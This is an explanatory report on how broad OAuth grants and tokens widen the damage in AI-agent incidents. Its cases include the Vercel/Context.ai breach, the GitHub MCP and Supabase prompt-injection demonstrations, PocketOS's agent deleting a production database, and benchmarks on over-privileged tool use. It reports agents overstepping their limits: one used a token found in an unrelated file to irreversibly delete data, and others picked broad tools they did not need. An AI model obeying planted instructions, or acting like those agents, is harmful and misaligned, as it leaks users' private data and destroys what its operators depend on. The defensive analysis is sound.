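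One of these breaches also shows that credentials found in stolen data can give an attacker access to more systems. The coding-tool company Cursor had given its supplier Fireworks AI a key to a store of coding-session records. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker obtained the key through Fireworks, copied the records and found credentials in some of them. The attacker used these to enter Cursor's business software, which held further credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. The attacker later used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

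## Vercel and Context.ai, 2026: one employee's broad grant

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies and maintains Next.js, a popular tool for building them. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems and read secrets belonging to some of its customers. The attacker got in with a token stolen from Context.ai, an AI company, much as thieves had used Drift's tokens the year before. Unlike Drift's customers, Vercel had never chosen to use the company it was breached through, and was connected to Context.ai only because one employee had signed up.

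### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Both companies published bulletins, but each has first-hand knowledge of only part of the incident. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) covers the beginning. In June 2025, the company released AI Office Suite, a self-service product in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications through a third-party service that Context.ai does not name. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. In April, it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of them to access Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's mail, files and calendars.

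Context.ai says the tokens were stolen before the shutdown. The shutdown would not by itself have cancelled them, and the company's statement does not mention revoking users' tokens in March. Revoking them might have stopped the attack, depending on how far the attacker had already got.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment and through further systems, where they listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive".

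Neither bulletin explains how the attacker got from holding a token to being able to sign in as the user, which is a different kind of access. What the attacker did next is also unclear, though Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests that they may have found passwords in mail or files, used the company's single sign-on, or gone through another connected tool. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore be sure which permission made the damage possible.

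The "sensitive" setting seems to have worked. Vercel's systems showed ordinary variables in plain text to any account with enough access, so encryption in storage did not protect them. Nobody can read sensitive variables back this way, and in April Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had obtained any, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. But developers had to turn the setting on for each variable. After the breach, Vercel said it would make "sensitive" the default for new variables.

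Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but its bulletin gives no total. Vercel also found compromised accounts that it considers unrelated to the incident. It warned customers that deleting a project would not protect them, because the stolen secrets could still be used to access other systems until someone replaced them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

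### What outside researchers added

The best-known detail of the case comes from a third party, Hudson Rock, which sells data on password-stealing malware infections. Its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that such malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee had searched for cheats for the game Roblox, and collected logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock calls this infection the "likely" origin of the breach, partly because its database holds no other infection at Context.ai. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, citing Context.ai's bulletin, which does not mention malware.

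Accounts of the sign-up differ too. According to The Hacker News, OX Security traced the attack to a Context.ai browser extension the employee had installed and signed into with a work account. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that Google had removed a Context.ai extension from its store on 27 March, and that the extension had a separate grant to read Google Drive files. The employee may have used both the extension and the office suite. Context.ai's account deserves more weight on this point because the company had its own records of who signed up.

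Trend Micro also describes one customer's unverified report that OpenAI warned him of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure. He said he had stored the key only at Vercel. If he was right, at least one stolen secret had leaked before customers knew to replace theirs.

### A grant without a purchase

Context.ai says that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's OAuth settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel's bulletin calls Context.ai a tool "used by a Vercel employee" and does not discuss the grant or the settings. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that each company partly blamed the other and that Vercel declined to answer questions.

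The claim that the grant was broad therefore depends on Context.ai's account, and Context.ai had a reason to draw attention to Vercel's settings. Context.ai held the token, so it was in a good position to know what the grant covered, but it has not published the list of scopes that its own product requested.

No vendor review took place because nobody had bought anything. Companies usually start a review when someone asks for a contract or a payment, and a free sign-up involves neither. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" because Context.ai had a vendor's access but did not count as a vendor. Trend Micro concludes that companies should treat every authorized application as a vendor, with a review and periodic renewal.

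A full review of every application would overwhelm most security teams. Caltech announced that from 20 July 2026 it would restrict more than 1,300 third-party Google applications that it had not approved for university accounts, too many for any team to send each maker a questionnaire. A rule that applies when a user grants consent takes much less work, and both Google and Microsoft let administrators set one.

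### Who may consent

In Google Workspace, the main setting covers applications that an administrator has not yet configured. According to Google, employees can connect any of these applications by default, and the applications can request any data that the administrator has not restricted. An administrator can instead limit them to the user's name, email address and profile picture, or block them.

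Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Calendar, to applications they have approved. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, they can instead restrict just the scopes that Google classes as high-risk and let employees grant the others. The high-risk scopes include reading mail and reading all of a user's files, but not access to individual files that the user picks.

Microsoft's default is now stricter. Its managed policy, the default for new organizations, lets employees approve many permissions, but not those on a growing list in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*. Microsoft added broad access to files and sites to the list in the summer of 2025, then mail, calendars, chats and meetings that autumn. Contacts and tasks followed in June and July 2026, bringing the total to 36 permissions, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional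 permissions*. Popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird are exempt. Organizations that had already set their own consent policy keep it, so an older company may still be more permissive.

The table shows how each setting would probably have affected a grant like the one Context.ai describes, assuming the grant included mail and files.

| Setting | What an employee can approve alone | Effect on the grant |
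|---|---|---|
| Google: any application (default) | All data the administrator has not restricted | Allows it |
| Google: high-risk scopes restricted | Lower-risk scopes and unrestricted services | Blocks mail and general file access |
| Google: sign-in information only | Name, email address and picture | Blocks all access to mail and files |
| Google: no unconfigured applications | Nothing | Blocks the connection |
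| Microsoft: managed policy (default for new organizations) | Permissions outside the list of 36 | Blocks mail and broad file access if the request came after the change |
| Microsoft: verified publishers and low-impact permissions | Permissions the administrator has classed as low-impact | Blocks mail and files unless the administrator classed them as low-impact |
| Microsoft: no user consent | Nothing | Blocks the connection |

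Context.ai's remark about Vercel's settings is consistent with Google's default, although Vercel has not confirmed which setting it used. Under any of Google's three stricter settings, the token would probably not have given the attacker the employee's mail or general access to files. The employee could still have asked for approval, and a busy administrator might have granted it.

The date of a grant also matters. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) states that people who had already consented to an application could keep using it. Context.ai launched its suite in June 2025, before either of that year's changes was complete. At a company using Microsoft 365, an employee who signed up in the first weeks could have given it access to mail and files, and the grant would have remained valid after both changes. By contrast, when an administrator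 restricts a Google service, existing applications that the administrator has not trusted stop working and Google revokes their tokens.

Official advice differs on how much employees should be allowed to approve. Maester, a tool for checking Microsoft settings, cites a Microsoft recommendation to let employees approve selected permissions for apps from verified publishers. It also cites a baseline from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lets only administrators give consent. Microsoft's approach depends on choosing sensibly which permissions count as low-impact.

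### What a consent screen conveys

Small differences in a consent screen's wording can reflect different levels of access, and they are easy to miss. In the Microsoft texts that Topedia collected, "Read your mail" covers one mailbox, while "Read mail you can access" adds any mailbox that colleagues have shared with the user. "Read and write access to your mail" lets an application delete messages but not send them. "Have full access to all files you have access to" includes permission to delete them.

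These labels describe the kind of data an application may access and the actions it may take, but not how much data there is, where the application's maker stores the token, or which other companies handle the requests. The Vercel employee also could not have learned from any label that a work account might lead to customers' secrets. That depended on how Vercel had connected its own systems, which neither Google nor Context.ai could describe on a consent screen.

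People also accept permission requests because they are usually partway through setting up something they want, and refusing often means doing without it. They benefit immediately, while most of the possible harm falls on their employer. Even a very broad request from an AI agent may seem reasonable, because an agent that works across several applications needs access to them. Neither bulletin explains why the Vercel employee accepted, and carelessness is not the only possible explanation.

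Better permission screens can help a little. Google (2025) introduced one for scripts and add-ons built with its Apps Script tool that lets users choose which of the requested scopes to approve. This helps someone who knows that a task needs access to spreadsheets but not forms. It helps much less when people don't know what the task requires, and users can still approve every scope.

### How few companies watch their grants

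A company that lets employees approve OAuth grants could still review those grants afterwards. Material Security reports in an article contributed to The Hacker News that 45% of organizations do nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale. Another 33% monitor them manually, for example with spreadsheets or occasional reviews. Yet 80% of security leaders in its research considered unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk.

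Material Security sells automated monitoring of these grants, and the article does not give the number of respondents or explain how the company chose them. The article also attributes the Drift theft to probable phishing, contrary to Mandiant's findings. The percentages are best read as a sign that weak monitoring is common, and they may overstate the problem because a company that blocks employee consent has fewer grants to watch.

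Basic monitoring does not require a new product, because Google's administrator console already lists the applications that have accessed company data, with the number of users and the scopes each one requested. New entries typically appear within a day or two. An administrator at Vercel who checked the list could probably have found Context.ai there, if the list was short enough to read. Sorting by scope helps, because an application with one user and full mail access deserves attention before one with 300 users and access only to their names.

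A list of grants would not have shown that someone had stolen the token. Material Security recommends monitoring what applications do with their access, including any sudden increase in the data they read. Such monitoring might have caught the attacker, but neither bulletin describes the requests made with the token, so there is no way to tell.

### Blocking consent and the risk of workarounds

The usual objection to blocking is that employees will work around it. Someone who can't connect an AI tool to a work account may copy documents into a personal account, forward mail to it, or paste an API key into the tool's settings. The company then has no record of the connection and no grant to revoke. Material Security argues that banning AI tools is not viable for most organizations. Blocking also creates work for administrators, as Tenable's *Ensure 'User consent for applications' is set* acknowledges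 while recommending it.

The objection is plausible, though none of these sources measures how often employees resort to workarounds or how much harm this causes. Some workarounds expose less than the grant they replace. Copying one presentation into a personal account exposes only that presentation, while a broad grant may expose years of mail and every file the employee can open. Pasting in an API key with wide access could be worse than either.

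The objection is strongest where employees have no way to request approval. Under Microsoft's managed policy, they can do so only if an administrator has set up the request process. If a company accepts the default and skips this step, its employees cannot ask. Google added a similar process for business users with its *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025). An administrator's decision applies to everyone in the same organizational unit, so approving one person's request can open the application to a whole department. The administrator can restrict the application to named scopes by choosing the "Specific Google data" setting.

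A sensible policy lets employees approve low-risk scopes themselves, such as basic sign-in details and files they pick one at a time, and sends everything else to someone who answers quickly. The sales manager's scheduling assistant would need approval under this policy because it reads mail. She has little reason to forward customers' messages to a personal account if the answer comes the same day, but she probably will if it takes three weeks.

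## GitHub's official MCP server: honest software with a broad token

The thieves in the Drift and Context.ai cases needed stolen tokens. In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for AI agents, showed how an outsider could get private data out of a GitHub account without stealing a credential or using malicious software. The victim only had to connect an AI assistant to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. Because GitHub writes that server, a security team that trusts well-known vendors would have had little reason to examine it closely.

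### The demonstration

GitHub stores each project in a repository, which is either public or private. In most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, a message that reports a bug or asks for a change. Developers propose code changes by opening a pull request, and anyone can read the pull requests in a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository, for a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to the account through the MCP server, with access to all the repositories. They then posed as a stranger and, in the game's repository, opened an issue containing instructions for an AI agent.

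The instructions had no effect until the account's owner asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude then read the stranger's issue and followed the instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. It copied information from the private repositories into a new pull request in the game's repository, where the stranger could see it. The pull request revealed details of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

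By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive user might have wondered why a question about a public game required access to private repositories. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

*MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), appears to present the same case as a real attack from early 2025. Invariant Labs' first-hand account, which is more reliable, describes a test on demonstration repositories. It does not report how many attempts the researchers made. The test is good evidence that the attack was possible, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

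### Why reviewing the code would not have helped

Every part of the system worked as intended. The server fetched the issue the agent requested. GitHub checked the token, which permitted access to the private repositories, and the server opened a valid pull request. A reviewer who read all of the server's code would have found the tools GitHub advertises, which read issues, read files and open pull requests.

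Invariant Labs therefore does not blame the server's code, and argues that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server. Sam Morrow, who leads the server's development, accepted the attack as valid in an April 2026 conference talk, *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*. According to the conference's written account, Morrow (2026) described the underlying conflict as unresolved, because an attacker can misuse the same access and actions that make an agent useful.

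The danger came from which repositories the token covered, who could write text the agent would read, and where the agent could post, none of which was in the code. A reviewer could have learned all three from the token's settings and GitHub's rules for public repositories, probably in less time than it takes to read one source file.

### Two tests for a dangerous combination

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for his three conditions for data theft and uses the GitHub case as an example of one MCP server that supplies all of them. The private repositories held the private data, the public issue held the untrusted content, and the pull request carried the data out.

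The means of sending data out is often the hardest of the three to recognize. An agent can leak data through any tool that makes a web request, and even by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison notes that AI vendors have usually fixed such attacks in their own products by blocking the route out. They cannot do this for a user who combines tools from several vendors, because no single vendor controls the combination.

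Errico and colleagues describe a product manager whose agent is connected to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer-support system. A malicious instruction in any of these could make the agent take data from the others, even if the system containing the instruction held nothing sensitive.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

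- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

Invariant Labs' agent had all three properties. Its owner could have removed A by letting it read only issues written by trusted colleagues, or B by giving it a token that couldn't access the private repositories. To limit C, the owner could have required the agent to get approval before each post, but this protects the data only if the owner reads each request.

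Meta's rule covers more harm than Willison's test because property C includes changing things. An agent that deletes code on a stranger's instructions does damage even if no data leaves the account. However, both tests give only a yes or no, so a token for one private repository fails them just as a token for 500 does, although the second could do its owner far more harm. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

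### How broad the server is now

In August 2025, Willison (2025) reported Geoffrey Huntley's estimate that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools to an agent and that their definitions took up 55,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes, not access tokens). In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it had cut this use by about 23,000 tokens, or 50%, which implies about 46,000 before the change.

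Morrow recalled that the number of tools had peaked above 100 and put the default set at about 40 by April 2026. PolicyLayer's *The GitHub MCP server costs 14,406 tokens before the first call* gives an undated count of 86 tools, so the count probably covers more than the default set. These figures come from different versions and methods, so they don't form a reliable trend.

GitHub shortened the server's tool list mainly because long lists made agents perform worse. A shorter list also leaves a hijacked agent with fewer possible actions. But version 1.4.0, from June 2026, still loads five groups of tools by default, including those for repositories, issues and pull requests (GitHub, 2026). This default set is broad enough for Invariant Labs' attack.

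### What the server's settings prevent

Users can choose which groups of tools to load, and since December 2025 they have also been able to choose individual tools on GitHub's hosted server. GitHub (2025) gave the example of someone who needs only one tool for reading files and one for reading pull requests, but would have had to load 27 tools to get them. Choosing tools prevents the agent from calling the others through the server, but it is easy to overlook a tool that can publish data. If the user removes the tool that opens pull requests, the agent can still publish data in a comment on a public issue. Adding the tools for gists, GitHub's short shared files, gives the agent another place to publish.

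Read-only mode is safer because it removes every tool that writes, even one the user has requested by name. It would have prevented the pull request in Invariant Labs' test. The agent could still have read the private repositories and then leaked their contents through a second connector that could post. Morrow reported that only about 17% of users had turned read-only mode on, and that most kept the default settings.

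Both settings control the server but leave the access token unchanged. Morrow also said that many MCP users kept access tokens in plain text where their agents could reach them, and that these tokens were often long-lived and had too many permissions. A coding agent that can run commands could use such a token to contact GitHub directly, and the server's read-only mode would not stop it.

The type of token therefore matters more. GitHub's older "classic" tokens and its OAuth grants use broad scopes. GitHub lists the same scope, "repo", for reading an issue, editing one and opening a pull request, so a token with this scope cannot allow reading issues without also allowing the other two actions. When a user connects through OAuth, the server can ask for a missing scope when a tool needs it. The user can refuse, but the request would probably not appear during this attack, since the scope for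 reading the issue already covers opening the pull request.

A fine-grained token lets its owner select repositories and choose read or write access for each kind of data. The server still shows the agent every tool, but GitHub refuses any request the token does not permit. The limit also holds if the agent bypasses the server, unless it finds a broader token elsewhere.

GitHub has also tried to keep hostile text away from the agent. Its server now removes invisible characters and hidden passages from issues and pull requests, although a stranger can still write instructions in visible text. In public repositories, an optional "lockdown mode" also hides content from the agent if its author lacks permission to change the code.

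Lockdown mode would have blocked the stranger's issue if the agent had opened it individually. GitHub's list of affected tools does not include those for listing or searching issues, so users should test these before relying on the mode. It also doesn't suit maintainers who want an agent to summarize strangers' bug reports, because it hides those reports. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw in the filter itself on shared servers, which used the first user's credentials for later users' lockdown checks. GitHub fixed it in version 1.1.2.

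### The same instruction under three grants

Suppose the owner of the Pacman game asks an agent to summarize the open issues, and one issue contains an instruction like Invariant Labs'. The table covers the case where the agent follows that instruction, has no other tools or credentials, and acts without approval.

| Access to repositories | What the instruction could achieve | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
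|---|---|---|---|
| All, read and write | Publish private data, and change code or issues in any repository the owner can edit | All three conditions | A, B and C |
| The public game only, read and write | Post false comments, alter issues and add harmful code to the game | No private data | A and C, plus B if the game counts as a sensitive system |
| The public game only, read only | Make the summary false or misleading | Untrusted content only | A |

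Limiting the token to one repository prevents the theft, because GitHub would reject the agent's request for the private ones even if the model is fooled and the owner approves every call without looking.

If the agent has write access to the game's repository, a stranger could still use it to plant code that reaches the computers of people who install the game. The game's code is public, so there may be no private data to protect, but Meta's rule also covers sensitive systems, and an owner with many users should probably treat the repository as one. Requiring another person to approve changes before they are merged would reduce this risk, as would a token that can write to issues but not to code.

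With read-only access, the remaining harm is a bad summary, which could include a malicious link. Summarizing issues requires only read access, so the owner loses nothing by limiting the token to that. Fixing the bugs would require write access.

The table would look different if the one repository were private. If a company's software copied customers' complaints into it as issues, a read-only agent would handle both untrusted text and private data, and any other tool that can reach the internet would complete the trifecta.

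Some jobs need both public and private repositories, such as answering a public bug report with the help of private design notes. Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid for agents and proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. It sells a product that enforces such rules, but an owner can get much the same effect with two narrow tokens and two sessions. GitHub already recommends separate tokens for different projects. Either way, a person has to carry information from the private session to the public one, which is slower but gives them a chance to notice what is about to become public.

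### Supabase, 2025: a support ticket and a database

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack through the MCP server of Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers. In their scenario, as Willison (2025) describes it, a developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. A customer has put instructions in one of the tickets. The agent follows them, reading private data elsewhere in the database and writing it into the support conversation, where the customer can read it.

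The database had row-level security, rules that limit which records each user can see. Willison writes that the agent's account bypassed these rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects to the word "bypass" because the rules remain in force, but concedes that the server was operating with higher privileges in this case. The distinction would matter little to a customer whose data leaked, since the rules did not restrict the agent's account.

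Supabase also said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow instructions in them, tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with software that detects dangerous text. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Supabase now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of a working application. They can use a development database or an anonymized copy instead. This is safer than read-only mode because a hijacked agent has no real customer records to steal. But it is impractical for an agent whose job is to answer real customers, and Supabase acknowledged that many of its users build directly on their production databases.

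Supabase lets users who connect real data turn on read-only mode, limit access to one project and choose which groups of tools to enable. Willison (2025) points out that Supabase's documentation already recommended the first two, and that read-only mode would have stopped this attack from leaking data because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, which is correct if the agent has another tool that can send data out.

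### What better models change

Invariant Labs tested Claude 4 Opus, which was new in May 2025, and newer models may well refuse the same instruction. Researchers were still building tests for such attacks a year later. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a simulated GitHub for testing whether hostile text in issues, code or pull-request discussions can manipulate an agent.

Better resistance reduces the probability of misuse but not the token's reach. For a company with thousands of agent sessions a day, it could still prevent many incidents. But an attacker can try repeatedly, since opening an issue costs almost nothing. If a model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

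1 − rⁿ

If a model resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse an exact copy, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this calculation suggests. A resistance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether they adapted their attacks.

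Willison objected similarly in 2025 to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he called "very much a failing grade" in web security. A model that is sometimes fooled is more acceptable when its permissions are narrower. His standard is appropriate for an agent that can read a company's private code, but too strict for one that can do no worse than misreport bugs in a public game.

Greater confidence in models can also lead people to remove other protections. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for three subscription plans. In this mode, the agent carries out many actions without asking the user first. Users are therefore less likely to see a request to open a private repository, which gives them more reason to exclude private repositories from the token's access.

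## Damage without an attacker: access given for one purpose and used for another

A broad token can also cause unintended harm when nobody steals it or plants instructions for an agent to read. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent used a token that the company had created for managing web domains.

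### PocketOS and Railway

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after a coding agent deleted his company's production database. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

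Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool. He says Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches his on the main facts. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and the token covered the whole Railway account, the broadest access Railway offers. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it, although people who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

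The two accounts differ on whether Crane could have used a narrower token. He wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed" but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment within a project, and a token limited to staging could not have touched production. It lists no token limited to one kind of operation, however, such as managing domains. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest token would probably have let the agent delete the production volume.

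Under Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an outside application's permissions also depend on a role and a choice of workspaces or projects. Narrower tokens were feasible, since another hosting company, DigitalOcean (2024), had introduced tokens limited to particular actions two years earlier.

### Backups that the same token could delete

Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane's most recent usable copy was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers, the rental businesses, rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings.

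Crane's post drew millions of views, but he wrote it before Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies of customer data in case of disaster. He does not say which copy Railway used.

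A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original data. At PocketOS, one request could delete both the volume and its backups. A company can avoid this by keeping backups in a separate account, whose credentials are kept away from agents and developers' laptops. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add copies, but not to delete or overwrite old ones. With daily backups of this kind, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings and would not have had to wait for Railway.

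Railway has since changed its API so that volume deletions take effect only after 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token choices clearer. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes a little-used database on Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end before anyone returns to work on Monday. The delay also does not help if an agent connects to the database and deletes its records but leaves the volume in place.

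### Amazon's Kiro and the question of blame

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a disruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries.

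These explanations are compatible, because a role can permit a deletion that an agent then chooses to carry out. According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which is not a denial that they were involved. In the formula for expected loss, Amazon's explanation concerns reach, while the newspaper's sources described what made misuse likely.

Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because an administrator can correct a role in an afternoon and the fix applies to every person and program that uses the role. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which controls access rather than changing Kiro.

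But an engineer who could have done the same thing might not have. Companies often give experienced staff more access than they need and rely on their judgement not to use it. When an engineer hands that role to an agent, the agent has the same access but different judgement. The distinction between an access problem and an AI problem therefore matters to anyone deciding whether an agent may inherit an engineer's permissions, and Amazon gave no evidence on that point in its statement. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the access explanation. The newspaper's sources were anonymous.

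A similar argument followed over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

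### Instructions and limits

PocketOS had told its agent to be careful. When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event, but it is better evidence of which rules were in force. Crane says it matches both Cursor's published instructions and his company's own.

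One rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, and whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen this way of destroying data. A sensible person would have understood the rule's purpose and applied it more widely. An instruction to an agent is advice, so it works only if the agent recognizes that it applies and follows it every time.

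A missing permission blocks an action regardless of what the agent understands. The forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, by brezzy1337, describes a Railway customer's program that could create services but not delete them. Railway's API refused every attempt at deletion. A Railway employee explained that the program must be using an OAuth token without the necessary scope, and that a personal token would skip this check. The customer wanted the deletion to work, but the API would also have refused it if an agent had attempted it on a bad guess.

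However, a limit applies only to the credential that carries it. Giving PocketOS's agent a narrow token for staging would not have helped while the agent could also read a broader one from a file. Restricting what employees can access does not necessarily restrict tokens either. Railway notes that its access groups, which control the projects people can see, do not change what a workspace token can reach.

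Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk. An agent can still bypass this server, as it can GitHub's, by using a token left on the machine, so he goes too far when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Asking a person to approve each action only partly limits this kind of damage. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests were presumably harmless. Even an attentive user might have approved the request that deleted PocketOS's data, because it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that the volume held the production database.

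### How often agents choose the broader tool

Two incidents cannot show how common this behaviour is. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured it with ToolPrivBench, a simulation of 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives an agent one task and six tools that can each complete it, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the limited tools were sufficient.

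The researchers made the limited tools fail at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every limited one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were between 10% and 30%, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%.

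Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool after trying one limited tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. PocketOS's agent also took a drastic step after an ordinary failure. The percentages would not apply to real work, where an agent seldom has six interchangeable tools and may meet fewer errors.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. It tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. It also tested labels that gave each tool's privilege level. Besides the original measure, it counted every use of a broad tool, even after the agent had tried all three limited ones. This second count is more revealing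 because each limited tool worked on the second attempt, so the agent never needed a broad one. The table gives the results for the five larger models.

| Model | Used a broad tool, no guidance | With the instruction | With instruction and labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
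| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The instruction is easy to add and clearly helped four of the five models. DeepSeek's rate rose, perhaps because the instruction also led it to finish more of the tasks. Labels alone mostly changed the order in which the agent tried tools. On several models, it tried more of the limited tools but then used a broad one anyway.

No guidance brought any of these rates to zero. Removing the three broad tools would have done so for every model, and every task would still have been possible. Some real tasks need the broader tool, though, and an owner has to grant it for those tasks.

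Training can also reduce the tendency. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer limited tools, and its rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in general abilities. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, was less dependable. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because changing an employee's manager isn't harmful, so there was no request to refuse.

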